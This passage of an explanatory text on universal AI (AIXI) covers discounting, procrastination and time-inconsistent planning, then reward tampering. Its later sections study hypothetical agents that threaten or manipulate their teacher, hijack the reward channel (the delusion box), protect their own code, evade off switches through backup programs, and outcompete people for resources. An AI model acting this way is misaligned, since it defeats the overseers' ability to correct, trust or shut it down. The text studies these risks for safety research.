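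Limiting an agent's lifetime reward to 1 works well for a measure of intelligence, which has to compare agents across all environments, but it does not help a robot's owners much. If their teacher gave the robot 0.01 for each good day, the robot would reach the limit after 100 good days. To keep rewarding it for longer, the teacher would have to give less and less for the same work. Someone would have to decide how fast the rewards shrink, which again means choosing a discount function.

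### Which discounts let an agent learn to act well

An agent that starts out ignorant should eventually do well. Lattimore and Hutter defined this in two ways for the class of all deterministic computable environments. Both definitions use the gap at each step between the agent's value and the best value possible from there, divided by $\Gamma_t$. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap goes to zero. Weak asymptotic optimality only requires the gap's average over time to go to zero, so the agent may keep making serious mistakes forever if they become rare enough.

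Provably, no agent is strongly asymptotically optimal under any computable discount function. A strongly optimal agent would eventually have to stop long explorations, and would then miss any reward that only a long exploration reveals. Weak asymptotic optimality is possible with geometric discounting but impossible with weights of $1/(t(t+1))$.

The proof for the quadratic case uses two buttons. In the first environment, "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 1/4. An agent that does well there on average must press "up" nearly all the time. The second environment looks the same, except that if the agent presses "down" without a break from some step $t$ to step $2t$, "down" gives 1 from then on. For an agent that looks $t$ steps ahead, pressing "down" for that long is worth at least 5/8, against 1/2 for pressing "up". To find the hidden reward, the agent would have to keep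 making such attempts as it ages. An attempt from step 10,000 to step 20,000 takes up half its life so far, and repeated attempts of this relative length would prevent it from doing well on average in the first environment.

Under geometric discounting the horizon stays constant, so the necessary explorations become a negligible part of a long life. Lattimore and Hutter constructed an agent that has a list of environments and usually acts as if the first one that fits its history were the true one. At step $t$, it has probability $1/t$ of starting a burst of $\log t$ random actions. The agent is incomputable, and they showed that no computable agent without access to random numbers can be weakly asymptotically optimal under any discount function.

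Under the definition, each agent is scored by its own discount function, so a shortsighted agent can do better without being a better learner. A reward hidden 10,000 steps away is worth practically nothing to a geometric agent with a horizon of 69 steps, so missing it hardly lowers its score. The quadratic agent fails because it gives weight to distant rewards that the geometric agent can ignore.

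Slot machines with fixed but unknown odds give the opposite result. According to Hutter, an agent that acts optimally under geometric discounting may settle on an inferior machine forever, whatever the value of $\gamma$. Once the other machine looks bad enough, the agent expects to lose more by trying it again than it could gain within its constant horizon. Quadratic discounting allows policies that approach the best possible value on slot machines and in a wider class of environments where the agent can recover from its mistakes. Choosing between two brands of floor polish is much more like choosing between slot machines than like pressing "down" for 10,000 days, so the evidence favours a growing horizon for ordinary household decisions.

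The guarantee for geometric discounting is also extremely slow to take effect. If the logarithm is to base 2, the bursts of exploration reach 69 steps only when the agent is $2^{69}$ steps old, which takes nearly 19 billion years at a thousand steps a second. A different schedule might be faster, but Lattimore and Hutter note that in practice people usually care about more immediate behaviour. Under their definition, an agent also counts as optimal even after it has trapped itself in a terrible state, since no policy could then do any better.

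AIXI does not meet the weak standard, because it can stop exploring. Lattimore and Hutter expected that adding an exploration component would fix this. They also expected their positive result to extend to horizons that grow no faster than the logarithm of the agent's age, and their negative result to extend to horizons that grow at least in proportion to its age.

### What the choice costs in computation

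Leike and Hutter compared a fixed lifetime with discounting over an infinite life for an agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best. Under Hutter's original definition of value, this agent is limit-computable if its lifetime is fixed, meaning that a program could give provisional answers that eventually settle. With an infinite life, the agent is not limit-computable for at least some universal machines, because the original definition counts only futures in which it survives forever. No program can reliably identify those futures, even in the limit.

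They removed the difference by defining the value step by step, as the next reward plus the value of what follows. The shape of the discount function then doesn't affect limit-computability, provided a program can approximate the weights from below. The universal discount meets this condition, even though it is incomputable and so falls outside many of Lattimore and Hutter's theorems.

The choice matters much more for programs that people can run. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) presents algorithms that approximate AIXI's planning by sampling possible futures. A program can follow each sampled future for only finitely many steps, so its designers need to know how much they lose by stopping there. For this purpose, Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), replaces the half in the effective horizon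 with an arbitrary fraction $\varepsilon$, so that the $\varepsilon$-effective horizon covers all but $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the steps left out can change the value by at most 0.01 on a scale where a reward of 1 forever is worth 1. To stay within this limit, an agent with weights of $0.99^t$ must look 459 steps ahead at any age. A quadratic agent must look ahead 99 times its age, or 990,000 steps at age 10,000. An agent with weights of $t^{-1.1}$ must look ahead about $10^{20}$ times its age. No computer could simulate that many steps, so in practice this agent would have a much shorter horizon, limited by how many steps the computer can simulate.

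### A marginal or a central choice

Hutter thought the horizon might matter only marginally, as long as it is large enough and has a short description, such as $2^{2^{16}}$ steps. But he also thought it could become a central topic for AIXI, or for planning in any AI system.

By the time of *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter leaned towards the view that AIXI is essentially independent of its parameters, including the lifetime $m$, though nobody had proved it. He ranked this problem last among the open problems by importance and interest, and ranked the separate problem of finding a natural universal machine second.

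Hutter's work with Lattimore two years later does not fit that ranking. They found that the discount function can determine whether any agent, computable or not, learns to act well on average, so they called the choice crucial. They also described discounting as "a major philosophical challenge" and left open the question of how to choose a discount function.

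## Avoiding endless postponement and changes of mind

A badly chosen time preference can make an agent put off its task forever, for two unrelated reasons. The agent may have no best plan, because whatever date it picks for collecting its reward, a later one is better. Or it may have a best plan each day but abandon it later because its preferences change over time. Someone who sees only that the agent is idle cannot tell which problem it has, and fixing one may not fix the other.

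### When a later date is always better

Hutter warned in 2007 that "immortal agents are lazy", although the immortal agent in his example works without end. A robot earns nothing while it works, but $s$ days of work in a row entitle it to $s^2$ days of holiday with a reward of 1 each. If it lives for $m$ days, it earns the most by doing all its work first, for $s$ days where $s+s^2=m$. With a lifetime of 110 days, it works for 10 days and earns a total of 100. Splitting up the work earns less. For example, alternating two days of work with four of holiday brings only 72.

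A robot with 10,100 days works for the first 100, and one with 1,001,000 days works for the first 1,000. This is sensible, because the working share of its life falls from about 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. But the number of working days grows without limit as the lifetime does, so on any given day, however late, every robot with a long enough life is still working. An agent defined as the limit of these robots therefore works every day and never collects any reward.

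Adding up rewards over an infinite life does not help, because if the robot may return to work after a holiday, many plans have an infinite total reward, and the sum gives no way to choose between them. Hutter suspected that an unlimited lifetime does no harm where the effects of actions don't reach so far into the future, but he had no proof.

The same fault can arise when total reward is finite. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment that gives reward only once, when the agent first takes a certain action. Suppose the action is pressing a button, and a first press on day $t$ gives a reward of $1-1/t$. Pressing on day 10 gives 0.9, and pressing on day 100 gives 0.99. Without discounting, waiting one more day is always better, but never pressing gives 0, so no policy is optimal.

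Discounting gives the robot a best day to stop waiting. With weights of $\gamma^t$, waiting from day $t$ to day $t+1$ increases its discounted reward only while $t^2(1-\gamma)$ is below 1, so the best day is about $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$. For $\gamma=0.99$, days 10 and 11 are equally good. In the holiday example, a robot with the same weights does best by repeating a cycle of 11 days of work and 121 days of holiday.

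### Why continuity guarantees a best plan

Wyeth and Hutter proved that an optimal policy exists whenever the utility function is continuous, meaning that the range of utilities still possible narrows to the final utility as a history unfolds. The utility function in the button example is not continuous, because however long the robot has waited, it can still get a utility as close to 1 as it likes, but waiting forever gives it 0.

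Continuity is enough because we can construct a best policy from a series of policies whose values approach the highest value attainable. The robot has finitely many actions and possible inputs, so infinitely many of these policies must agree about the first day. Infinitely many of those must also agree about the second day, and so on. The actions they agree on form a new policy, the limit of the series. With a continuous utility function, policies that agree for long enough have nearly the same value, so the limit attains the highest value. In the button example, the policies of pressing on day 2, day 3, day 4 and so on have values that climb towards 1, but the limit of the series is never to press.

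A discounted sum of bounded rewards is continuous if the weights have a finite sum. With rewards between 0 and 1, the rewards after step $n$ can change the total by at most the remaining weight $\Gamma_{n+1}$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. Every discount function in the previous chapter's table that assigns a fixed weight to each date meets this condition, including the power and universal discounts.

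Designers who dislike discounting might accept any plan within 0.01 of the best possible value, such as pressing the button on day 100. But they would have to make the robot keep to the plan. If it chose again every morning, then from day 99 onwards "press tomorrow" would always be within the margin, and the robot could still wait forever. In the holiday example, no plan is even approximately best, because the totals have no upper limit.

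### Why average reward does not help

Another way to avoid discounting is to maximize the long-run average reward,

$$U=\lim_{m\to\infty}\frac{r_1+\cdots+r_m}{m}$$

This at least gives the holiday example a best plan. The robot can work for 1 day and rest for 1, then work for 2 and rest for 4, then work for 3 and rest for 9, and so on. After ten rounds it has collected a reward on 385 of 440 days. As the rounds continue, its average reward tends to 1.

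But a finite stretch of bad behaviour doesn't change the long-run average. A robot that idles for 10,000 days and then earns 1 a day has an average of 0.99 after a million days, and in the limit its average is 1, the same as if it had never idled. Each morning it can idle for another day without lowering that limit, so nothing in this criterion makes it start. The average is useless for the button, because a single reward averages 0 over infinitely many days, whenever the robot presses.

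A finer criterion, the differential gain, measures how far the total reward is above or below what the average reward would add up to over the same time. It would penalize the idle robot for its 10,000 lost days. According to Hutter, it works in some simple environments, but in general the difference may oscillate forever without converging.

Discounting and averaging are nevertheless closely related. In his 2006 paper, Hutter compared the average with the discounted value of the future, divided by the remaining weight so that a reward of 1 forever is worth 1:

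$$V_k=\frac{1}{\Gamma_k}\sum_{i=k}^{\infty}\gamma_i r_i$$

He proved that if the average and $V_k$ both converge over time, their limits are equal. This holds for every sequence of bounded rewards and every discount whose weights never rise. The result therefore doesn't cover the universal discount, whose weights go up and down.

Sometimes only one of the limits exists. If the robot gets reward 1 for one day, 0 for two days, 1 for three, 0 for four and so on, the average tends to 1/2. Under geometric discounting, $V_k$ keeps swinging between nearly 1 at the start of long good runs and nearly 0 at the start of long bad ones, because the runs eventually become much longer than the robot's horizon. Under quadratic discounting, the horizon grows faster than the runs, and $V_k$ tends to 1/2. If each run is instead twice as long as the last, the average swings between 1/3 and 2/3 forever, while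 $V_k$ under near-harmonic discounting still tends to 1/2. In general, if the horizon grows at least in proportion to age, $V_k$ has a limit whenever the average does. If the horizon grows at most in proportion to age, the average has a limit whenever $V_k$ does. Power discounts meet both conditions.

These theorems compare two scores for the same rewards, but they don't imply that an agent maximizing one score also maximizes the other. For example, the robot that works in blocks of 11 days averages 121/132, or about 0.92, although an average of 1 is possible.

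Raising $\gamma$ towards 1 narrows such gaps in well-behaved environments. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) uses this to find policies with nearly optimal average reward by solving a discounted problem. It does so for Markov decision processes, in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Hutter cautioned that the limit itself can behave very badly. In the button example, the best day to press is about day 100 for $\gamma=0.9999$ and about day 1,000 for $\gamma=0.999999$. In the limit the robot never presses, so designers have to stop at some value below 1.

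### Preferences that change as a date comes closer

An agent may fail to carry out its own best plan. Suppose a robot is building a shelf. It can hand over a rough version on day 25 for a reward of 10, or a finished one on day 30 for a reward of 15. It weights each reward by $1/(1+\text{delay})$, where the delay is the number of days until the reward.

| Seen from | Rough shelf, 10 on day 25 | Finished shelf, 15 on day 30 |
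|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 10/26 = 0.38 | 15/31 = 0.48 |
| Day 20 | 10/6 = 1.67 | 15/11 = 1.36 |

On day 0 the robot plans to finish the shelf. On day 20 it prefers to hand over the rough one, though it has learned nothing new about shelves or rewards. It values the two options equally on day 16, when the rewards are 9 and 14 days away, and after that it prefers the earlier reward.

Weights of this form are called hyperbolic, and economists use them to describe people's choices. Many people would rather have \$110 in 31 days than \$100 in 30 days, but a month later they take \$100 today over \$110 tomorrow. Geometric weights never cause such a reversal. For the shelf, the later reward is worth $1.5\,\gamma^5$ times the earlier one on every day before the handover, so a robot with $\gamma=0.95$ always prefers to finish, and one with $\gamma=0.9$ never does.

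The economist Robert Strotz (1955) showed in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* that if weights depend only on the delay, geometric discounting is the only kind that avoids this problem. He also considered how people might gain by restricting their own later choices.

### Which discounts keep plans stable

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, extended the result to agents whose discounting may change with age. Let $d_t^k$ be the weight that the agent gives at step $k$ to a reward at step $t$. Its discounting is time consistent if, in every environment, the plan that is best by today's weights remains best by later ones. They proved that this holds if and only if for each $k$ there is a positive number $\alpha_k$ such that

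$$d_t^k=\alpha_k\,d_t^1\qquad\text{for all } t\ge k$$

In words, the agent may rescale its weights as it ages, but only all of them together.

One direction of the proof is short, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies every policy's value by that number, so the best policy stays the best.

For the other direction, suppose the agent chooses between a reward $r_1$ at step $t_1$ and a reward $r_2$ at step $t_2$, with sizes that make it indifferent at the start. If the ratio between the two weights is different at step $k$, the agent then strictly prefers one of the rewards. If we reduce that reward slightly, the agent prefers the other one at the start but still prefers the reduced one at step $k$, so it changes its mind. A consistent agent must therefore keep the ratio between any two weights constant, which makes its weights at step $k$ proportional to its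 weights at the start.

If the weight depends only on the delay $n$, it can be written as $f(n)$. A day later the same reward has a delay of $n-1$, so consistency requires $f(n-1)=\alpha f(n)$ for every $n$. Each weight is then a fixed fraction of the one before, so discounting must be geometric, which is Strotz's result.

*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) states that almost all discounting other than geometric is inconsistent. This is true only when the weights depend on the delay until a reward rather than on its date. Any fixed list of weights $\gamma_t$ meets the consistency condition with $\alpha_k=1$. Designers who like the shape of the hyperbolic curve can therefore fix each date's weight as it looks on the first day, using an exponent slightly above 1 so that the weights have a finite sum, which gives a power discount.

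An agent with a power discount can still seem to change its mind. Suppose a robot weights reward on day $t$ by $1/(t(t+1))$. On day 0 it prefers a reward of 10 on day 5 to 15 on day 10. On day 20 it prefers 15 on day 30 to 10 on day 25, although the delays are again 5 and 10 days. The robot has not changed its mind, because on day 0 it would also have preferred 15 on day 30 to 10 on day 25.

The moving window used in chess programs is inconsistent, and it can bring back endless postponement. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, the agent can take one reward, worth 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on. If it cares only about the current step and the next, its best plan is always to wait one step and then take the reward. At the next step it makes the same plan again, so it never takes the reward. Unlike the undiscounted robot with the button, this agent has a best plan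 at every step. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) calls such inconsistency "an artifact of bad planning", because the agent wrongly predicts its own actions.

Small inconsistencies do little damage. Lattimore and Hutter showed that the loss, as judged at the start, is at most about the sum of the changes in the weights. Rounding errors are therefore harmless, as is cutting off a geometric discount at a great enough depth. With weights of $0.99^t$ and a search 459 steps deep, for example, the bound is about 2 per cent of the highest possible value. They added that serious trouble seems rare in game-playing programs, presumably because few games reward waiting in this way.

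### An agent that expects to change its mind

An agent that knows its preferences will change can plan for the change. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game, which has its own weights on future rewards and chooses only that step's action.

In their example, the agent can take a reward of 4 at once or take 1 and move on. If it moves on, it can get 3 at the second step, or 1 at the second step and 3 at the third. At the start, it weights rewards at the three steps by 2, 1 and 2, so taking the 4 is worth 8. Moving on is worth 2 + 3 = 5 if it then takes the 3 at the second step, and 2 + 1 + 6 = 9 if it waits for the third. A naive agent moves on, expecting 9. But at the second step its weights for the remaining two steps are 3 and 1, so it values the immediate 3 at 9 and waiting at 6. It takes the 3 and ends up with the outcome it first valued at 5.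 An agent that works backwards from the last choice foresees this and takes the 4.

A subgame perfect equilibrium is a policy from which no player would want to depart alone. Lattimore and Hutter proved that one always exists under their assumptions, but there may be several. The agent with the two-step window has exactly two: it would take the reward at any odd step in one, and at any even step in the other. This is because each player does better to wait if the next player will take the reward, and to take it now if the next player will wait. The first player can choose between 1/2 and 2/3, but in general the theory doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will follow. Lattimore and Hutter saw this as another reason to use consistent discounting from the start.

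Such foresight also gives an agent a motive to restrict its own later choices. On day 0 the robot with the shelf would give up a reward of nearly 0.1, the difference between 0.48 and 0.38, to have the rough version locked away until day 30. Designers should be wary of this motive, because a lock that keeps out the robot's later self may also keep out its owners.

### Procrastination in a simulation

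*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) tested these ideas on AIμ, the version of AIXI that knows its environment from the start, so learning could not cause its plans to change. In each 200-step run, the agent could take a reward of 4 at any step or move along a chain that gave nothing for five steps and 1,000 on the sixth. Taking the 4 sent it back to the start of the chain. The agent planned by sampling possible futures up to ten steps ahead, or seven for the power discount. At every step, the researchers compared its action with its plan from the step before.

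| Discount | Behaviour | Total reward | Actions that broke the last plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, $\gamma$ up to 0.4 | Took the 4 every time | 792 | 0 |
| Geometric, $\gamma=0.5$ | Wavered between the two | – | 0 |
| Geometric, $\gamma$ from 0.6 | Walked the chain every time | 33,000 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic, $\kappa$ below 1.8 | Took the 4 every time | 792 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic, $\kappa=1.8$ | Took the 4, always planning to start the chain next | 792 | 200 |
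| Hyperbolic, $\kappa$ above 1.8 | Walked the chain every time | 33,000 | 0 |
| Power, exponent 1.01 | Took the 4 for about 100 steps, then mixed, finally walked the chain | 15,412 | 0 |

The hyperbolic weights were $1/(1+\kappa\cdot\text{delay})$. At $\kappa=1.8$, the agent planned at every step to take one more small reward and then go for the large one, but it never did. Its actions and total reward were the same as those of a merely shortsighted agent, and only their plans differed.

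Lamont and colleagues concluded that the agents behaved as theory predicts, but the results contradict this. A larger $\kappa$ should make an agent more shortsighted, whereas their agents became more farsighted. At $\kappa=1.8$, the 1,000 is worth 100 at the start of the chain, far more than ten small rewards together, so an exact planner would set off at once. By the same formula, procrastination should begin only when $\kappa$ is a little above 8. At $\kappa=10$, setting off now is worth 19.6, while taking one more reward of 4 first is worth 20.4. The power discount doesn't fit the theory either. Even at the first step, its weights make the 1,000 worth about 164 and seven small rewards about 10, so the weights alone cannot explain 100 shortsighted steps. Either the program used different weights from the published ones or its search often missed the large reward. The experiment illustrates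 procrastination well, but designers shouldn't use it to choose $\kappa$.

### Tests for designers

To find out whether a best plan exists, designers can first check that the rewards are bounded and the weights have a finite sum. If they use a utility function instead, they can compare the utility of the history in which the agent waits forever with the highest utility still possible at each point along the way. If the gap never closes, a best plan may not exist. They can also calculate the best plan for increasingly long lifetimes. In the holiday example without discounting, the first reward moves from day 11 to day 101 to day 1,001 as the lifetime grows. With weights of $0.99^t$, it settles on day 12. An agent can pass these tests and still wait a long time, so designers should also check when the first reward arrives.

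Designers can check for changes of mind by calculating the ratio between the weights of two fixed dates as seen from several earlier days. If the ratio changes, some choice will make the agent reverse its plan. If designers cannot inspect the weights, they can ask the agent on different days to choose between the same two dated rewards, in an environment it already knows. If they keep the delays fixed instead of the dates, they will wrongly fail an agent with a power discount.

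Lamont and colleagues compared each action only with the plan from the step before. The robot with the shelf would pass this check, because by day 24 it already plans to hand over the rough version on day 25. Designers also need to keep the older plans and compare the day-25 action with what the robot intended on day 0. Lamont and colleagues used the shorter comparison because plans near the limit of the search are unreliable. For the longer comparison to work, the search has to reach well beyond the dates in question.

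## Why the agent may take control of its reward

A cleaning robot can neglect the kitchen even if its reward ranks histories correctly and has a sensible scale, and its discount keeps its plans stable. Cleaning raises its reward only because a teacher looks at the kitchen and sends her marks to the robot through a cable. AIXI is defined to maximize expected reward, so a robot running it will influence the teacher or the cable instead if it finds that this is an easier way to raise its reward.

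Hutter raised the problem in 2012 when he asked what a robot running AIXI would do if released into society. He expected it to manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward. He also asked whether it would take drugs, meaning hack its own reward system. He answered "likely no", because the robot would then die and its long-term reward would be small.

### Manipulating the teacher

The teacher is part of the environment, so AIXI learns what makes her give high marks just as it learns what makes a door open. In the earlier example, the robot earned 0.84 on a day of cleaning and 0.2 on a day at the charger. If it got full marks at the charger, it would earn 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. It might get them by showing her only the clean rooms, or by threatening to drop a plate for every mark below 1.

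A teacher can teach the robot that threats do not work by never giving in to them. A single lapse would show the robot that they sometimes do. A policy like this does not help against manipulation that she does not notice. Protecting the cable does not help either, because she really gave the marks it carries.

### Whether tampering shortens the robot's life

Hutter's answer about drugs is right for a robot that tampers carelessly. Suppose the robot can run for 1,000 days, does not discount future rewards, and receives a reward of 0.84 a day for cleaning. It can rewire its input so that the reward is always 1 a day. If it then stops charging its battery and fails after ten days, it gets a total reward of 10 instead of 840.

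But rewiring the reward changes nothing else. The robot can still read its battery gauge and plan, so it can fix its reward at 1, keep charging, and get a total reward of 1,000. Even if tampering adds a small constant risk of destruction each day, the robot still does better by tampering as long as the total risk over the 1,000 days is below about 30 per cent.

Hutter referred his readers to *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), in which Ring and Orseau reached a different answer. They pointed out that a reward maximizer that tampers with its reward, unlike a human drug user, can still reason and receive information from the world. Hutter's argument therefore holds only if the robot cannot tamper and look after itself at the same time.

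### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau used a device they called the delusion box to model an agent tampering with its input. Everything the agent receives from the world passes through the box, which at first leaves it unchanged. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box, and the program can replace any part of the input. Ring and Orseau asked what four universal agents, all modelled on AIXI but with different utility functions, would do with the box.

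| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in its input | Sets the reward to 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, as judged by its observations, as soon as possible | Produces observations that show the goal achieved |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of inputs it predicts correctly | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
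| Knowledge-seeking | The number and weight of candidate environments it rules out | Mostly leaves the box alone |

They backed these results with arguments rather than formal proofs. For the reinforcement-learning agent, let $P$ be the probability it gives to having a delusion box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if it has one but does not use it. Using the box is worth at least $P\cdot 1$, and not using it is worth at most $P\,\bar r+(1-P)\cdot 1$. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

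$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent with $\bar r=0.5$ will use it once it is two-thirds sure that the box exists.

The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal, but it uses the box at even lower values of $P$ because its utility halves with every step of delay. If cleaning the kitchen takes ten steps and a single false image of a clean kitchen satisfies the goal, the agent uses the box once $P$ exceeds $2^{1-10}$, or about 0.2 per cent. Removing the reward channel therefore does not prevent this behaviour if the designers define the goal by what the agent sees.

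The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents must replace their observations to get what they maximize, so they no longer observe the world. Ring and Orseau considered this closer to human drug use than the reward maximizer's behaviour is.

The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from the box in the long run, because it learns nothing more about the outside world from an input that it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argued this only for a version that already knows its environment, and expected the learning version to behave similarly. They concluded that such an agent may be the best basis for a general AI. However, it would be of little use in a household, because it might drop plates to learn how they break and would have no reason to clean up.

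The delusion box makes tampering easier than it would be for a real robot. The agent can use it without penalty, nobody outside can reach the box's program, and Ring and Orseau assumed that the agent had explored enough to know about it. A real robot would have to discover its reward channel, reach it, and stop its owners from repairing it.

### Staying alive to enjoy the reward

In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, so the agent could lose its original code. They compared the reward maximizer with a survival agent, which earns 1 for each step when its original code is intact and 0 otherwise.

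For simplicity, the argument allows only one change to the agent's code, which turns the agent into a "simpleton" that always sets the box to deliver a reward of 0. The reward maximizer then does best by setting its reward to 1 and preventing the change. It receives a reward of 1 on exactly the steps when its code is intact, as the survival agent does, so the two behave identically.

This reverses Hutter's argument. If the robot can protect itself, the prospect of death gives it no reason to leave its reward alone, and once it has tampered with the reward, protecting itself is all it has left to do. For the goal-seeking agent, Ring and Orseau mentioned hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways to reach safety. They also argued that in some environments a survival agent permanently stops exploring, for instance after an action that briefly deletes its code.

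The result covers one special case of an agent that knows its environment. Ring and Orseau thought it reasonable to expect a learning agent to do the same in the long run. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued earlier that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

### Two explanations for every reward

Ring and Orseau assumed that the agent knows it can tamper. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would infer this from its rewards. This was the opposite of Hutter's earlier answer, "likely no".

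When a teacher gives a robot a high mark for a clean kitchen, the robot has to work out what the mark was for. The goal hypothesis is that cleanliness brings reward. The signal hypothesis is that reward is whatever number the channel delivers, and a clean kitchen merely causes the teacher to send a high one. Both predict the same rewards while the channel works, so programs of both kinds remain in AIXI's mixture. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent".

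To tell the hypotheses apart, the robot has to create a situation in which they predict different rewards. It could leave the kitchen dirty for a day and send a 1 through the cable. The goal hypothesis predicts a low reward and the signal hypothesis predicts 1. The robot will receive 1, because its rewards come through the cable. No observation can refute the signal hypothesis, because the robot's reward is by definition whatever the cable delivers.

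The test is worth running even for a robot that doubts the signal hypothesis, as long as it gives that hypothesis a probability above about half a per cent. If the goal hypothesis is right, the robot loses at most one day's reward, 0.84. If the signal hypothesis is right, it can earn 1 instead of 0.84 on each of its remaining 1,000 days, a gain of 160.

The signal hypothesis has several versions because the agent can intervene at several points. *Environmental goals*, an article in the online AI safety encyclopedia Arbital, illustrates them with an agent that people reward for putting an apricot on a plate. The agent could make a fake apricot, take over the reward button, change what the button does, or control its own sensory input. Each method produces the same input without the real apricot that people wanted.

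### Six assumptions and the objections to them

The argument rests on six assumptions. Michael Cohen restated and defended them in his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, written for a forecasting prize. Some hold for AIXI by definition, while others are doubtful even for AIXI.

Assumption 1 is that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a person does. A machine therapist, for example, could hardly outperform a human one if it were worse at guessing why a patient is depressed. Critics object that an agent may understand where its reward comes from without pursuing it. A monk may know that a drug would feel better than any meditation and refuse it because it would change what he wants. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that must play one unfamiliar video game after another, fifty times each.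 To do well, it has to find out what produces reward in each game and then do that, and it could apply the same strategy elsewhere. He adds that people are a poor comparison because they have innate drives that they didn't learn from reward. He suspects that some of these drives block shortcuts, as when people who are full feel disgust at the idea of chewing food and spitting it out. The objection may be right about some trained systems, but AIXI by definition maximizes the reward it receives.

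Assumption 2 is that an advanced agent understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them. Cohen concedes that there may be exceptions, including a pessimistic agent he designed and agents that must stay close to what a person would do. He expects most such restrictions to make an agent less capable. AIXI satisfies the assumption because its formula counts what the agent will learn from an action as one of the action's consequences. It may still decide not to run the test if it has a dogmatic prior that predicts ruin if it touches the cable.

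Assumption 3 is that the agent is unlikely to start with a large bias against the signal hypothesis. Cohen accepts that this can fail for an agent that has only seen chessboards, because "winning brings reward" is much simpler than a theory about the Earth, a computer and a memory cell. But he argues that an agent doing useful work in the real world needs a model of that world anyway, and that the signal hypothesis then adds little complexity.

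For AIXI, we can measure in bits how strongly the prior must favor the goal hypothesis to prevent the test. With 1,000 days left, the robot would still run the test if the shortest program for the signal hypothesis were 7 bits longer than the one for the goal hypothesis. With a million days left, it would still run the test if the difference were 17 bits. The prior may instead favor the signal hypothesis, because "clean" is hard to define and could need the longer program. Designers could choose a universal machine on which their goal has a short description, but they would first have to define the goal precisely, and they use a teacher because they cannot do that.

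Assumption 4 is that the agent loses little by running the test, under both hypotheses. Owners might try to increase the loss by watching the cable and punishing any interference. Cohen answers that a single test with a small loss is enough, so his opponents must show that none exists. Sometimes the robot can learn the answer without acting. When the faulty cable in the first chapter turned the teacher's zero into full marks, the robot only had to hear her complain about the hidden dishes to learn that the reward follows the cable. The loss from a test would matter relatively more to an agent that cares only about the near future, and an agent that has stopped learning could not use the result. Cohen doubts that many developers would give up continued learning, and AIXI never stops learning.

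Under Assumption 5, if nobody can conceive of a theoretical argument that rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably bring it about. This assumption is less well supported than the earlier ones, because the lack of an impossibility proof is only weak evidence that something is possible. Cohen makes an exception for an agent sealed in a room with its operator, where opening the room ends the agent's episode. There might be an argument that rules out tampering in that setup, but he expects few developers to go to such trouble unless the law requires it. We need the assumption to conclude that the household robot could keep control of the cable for years, but not to conclude that it could intervene briefly, since a hand that can wash a plate can also pull out a cable.

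Assumption 6 is that a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a suboptimal one in a game that the advanced agent can win. Here the game is a contest with people over infrastructure and resources. Some doubt that anyone will ever build an agent capable of winning it. Cohen replies that his argument concerns only such agents, and he does not claim that human-level AI could win. AIXI does not obviously meet the assumption, since it is the best agent only on average over all environments. It starts with no knowledge of this world, whereas people already know a lot about it, so they could switch AIXI off while it was still learning to see.

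### What the agent does once it has control

A robot that receives the maximum reward still has a reason to guard its reward channel, because it could lose control of it. Suppose the maximum is 1 a day, the robot has 1,000 days left, and each day brings a 0.1 per cent risk that somebody takes the channel back and gives it no reward from then on. Its expected total reward is about 632. Cutting the daily risk to 0.01 per cent raises this to about 952, and cutting it to 0.001 per cent raises it to about 995. The gains shrink but never reach zero, and the robot has no other use for its resources.

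From this, Cohen and colleagues argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food, according to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*. In an article that The Decoder republished, Cohen and Hutter wrote that deploying such an agent "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

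Cohen considers several common safeguards inadequate. Having a person approve every action adds little protection, because an agent seeking power must avoid suspicious actions anyway. An off switch may be used too late, since the agent could first set up a second program to keep its reward channel secure after someone switches the agent off.

In his essay, Cohen estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe at 39 per cent or more if people develop general AI by 2070. He chose optimistic figures for each route to survival, such as effective laws, but most of these figures are judgements about politics and developers' habits. His argument about the two hypotheses is much stronger than the estimate. It implies that AIXI would very likely tamper with its reward if the robot can reach the reward channel. A catastrophe also requires the robot to defeat people, and Assumptions 5 and 6 give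 much weaker support for that.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similarly pessimistic conclusion without the signal hypothesis. They argue that a sufficiently capable AI tends to bring about a catastrophe if it pursues any fixed objective that judges actions by their outcomes, because human preferences are too complex to write down and the objective will always be partly wrong. They also observe that most known cases of reward hacking are harmless and that developers can typically correct the objective. If they are right, even a perfectly secure cable would not make a very capable agent safe.

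### Finding the true reward behind a corrupt one

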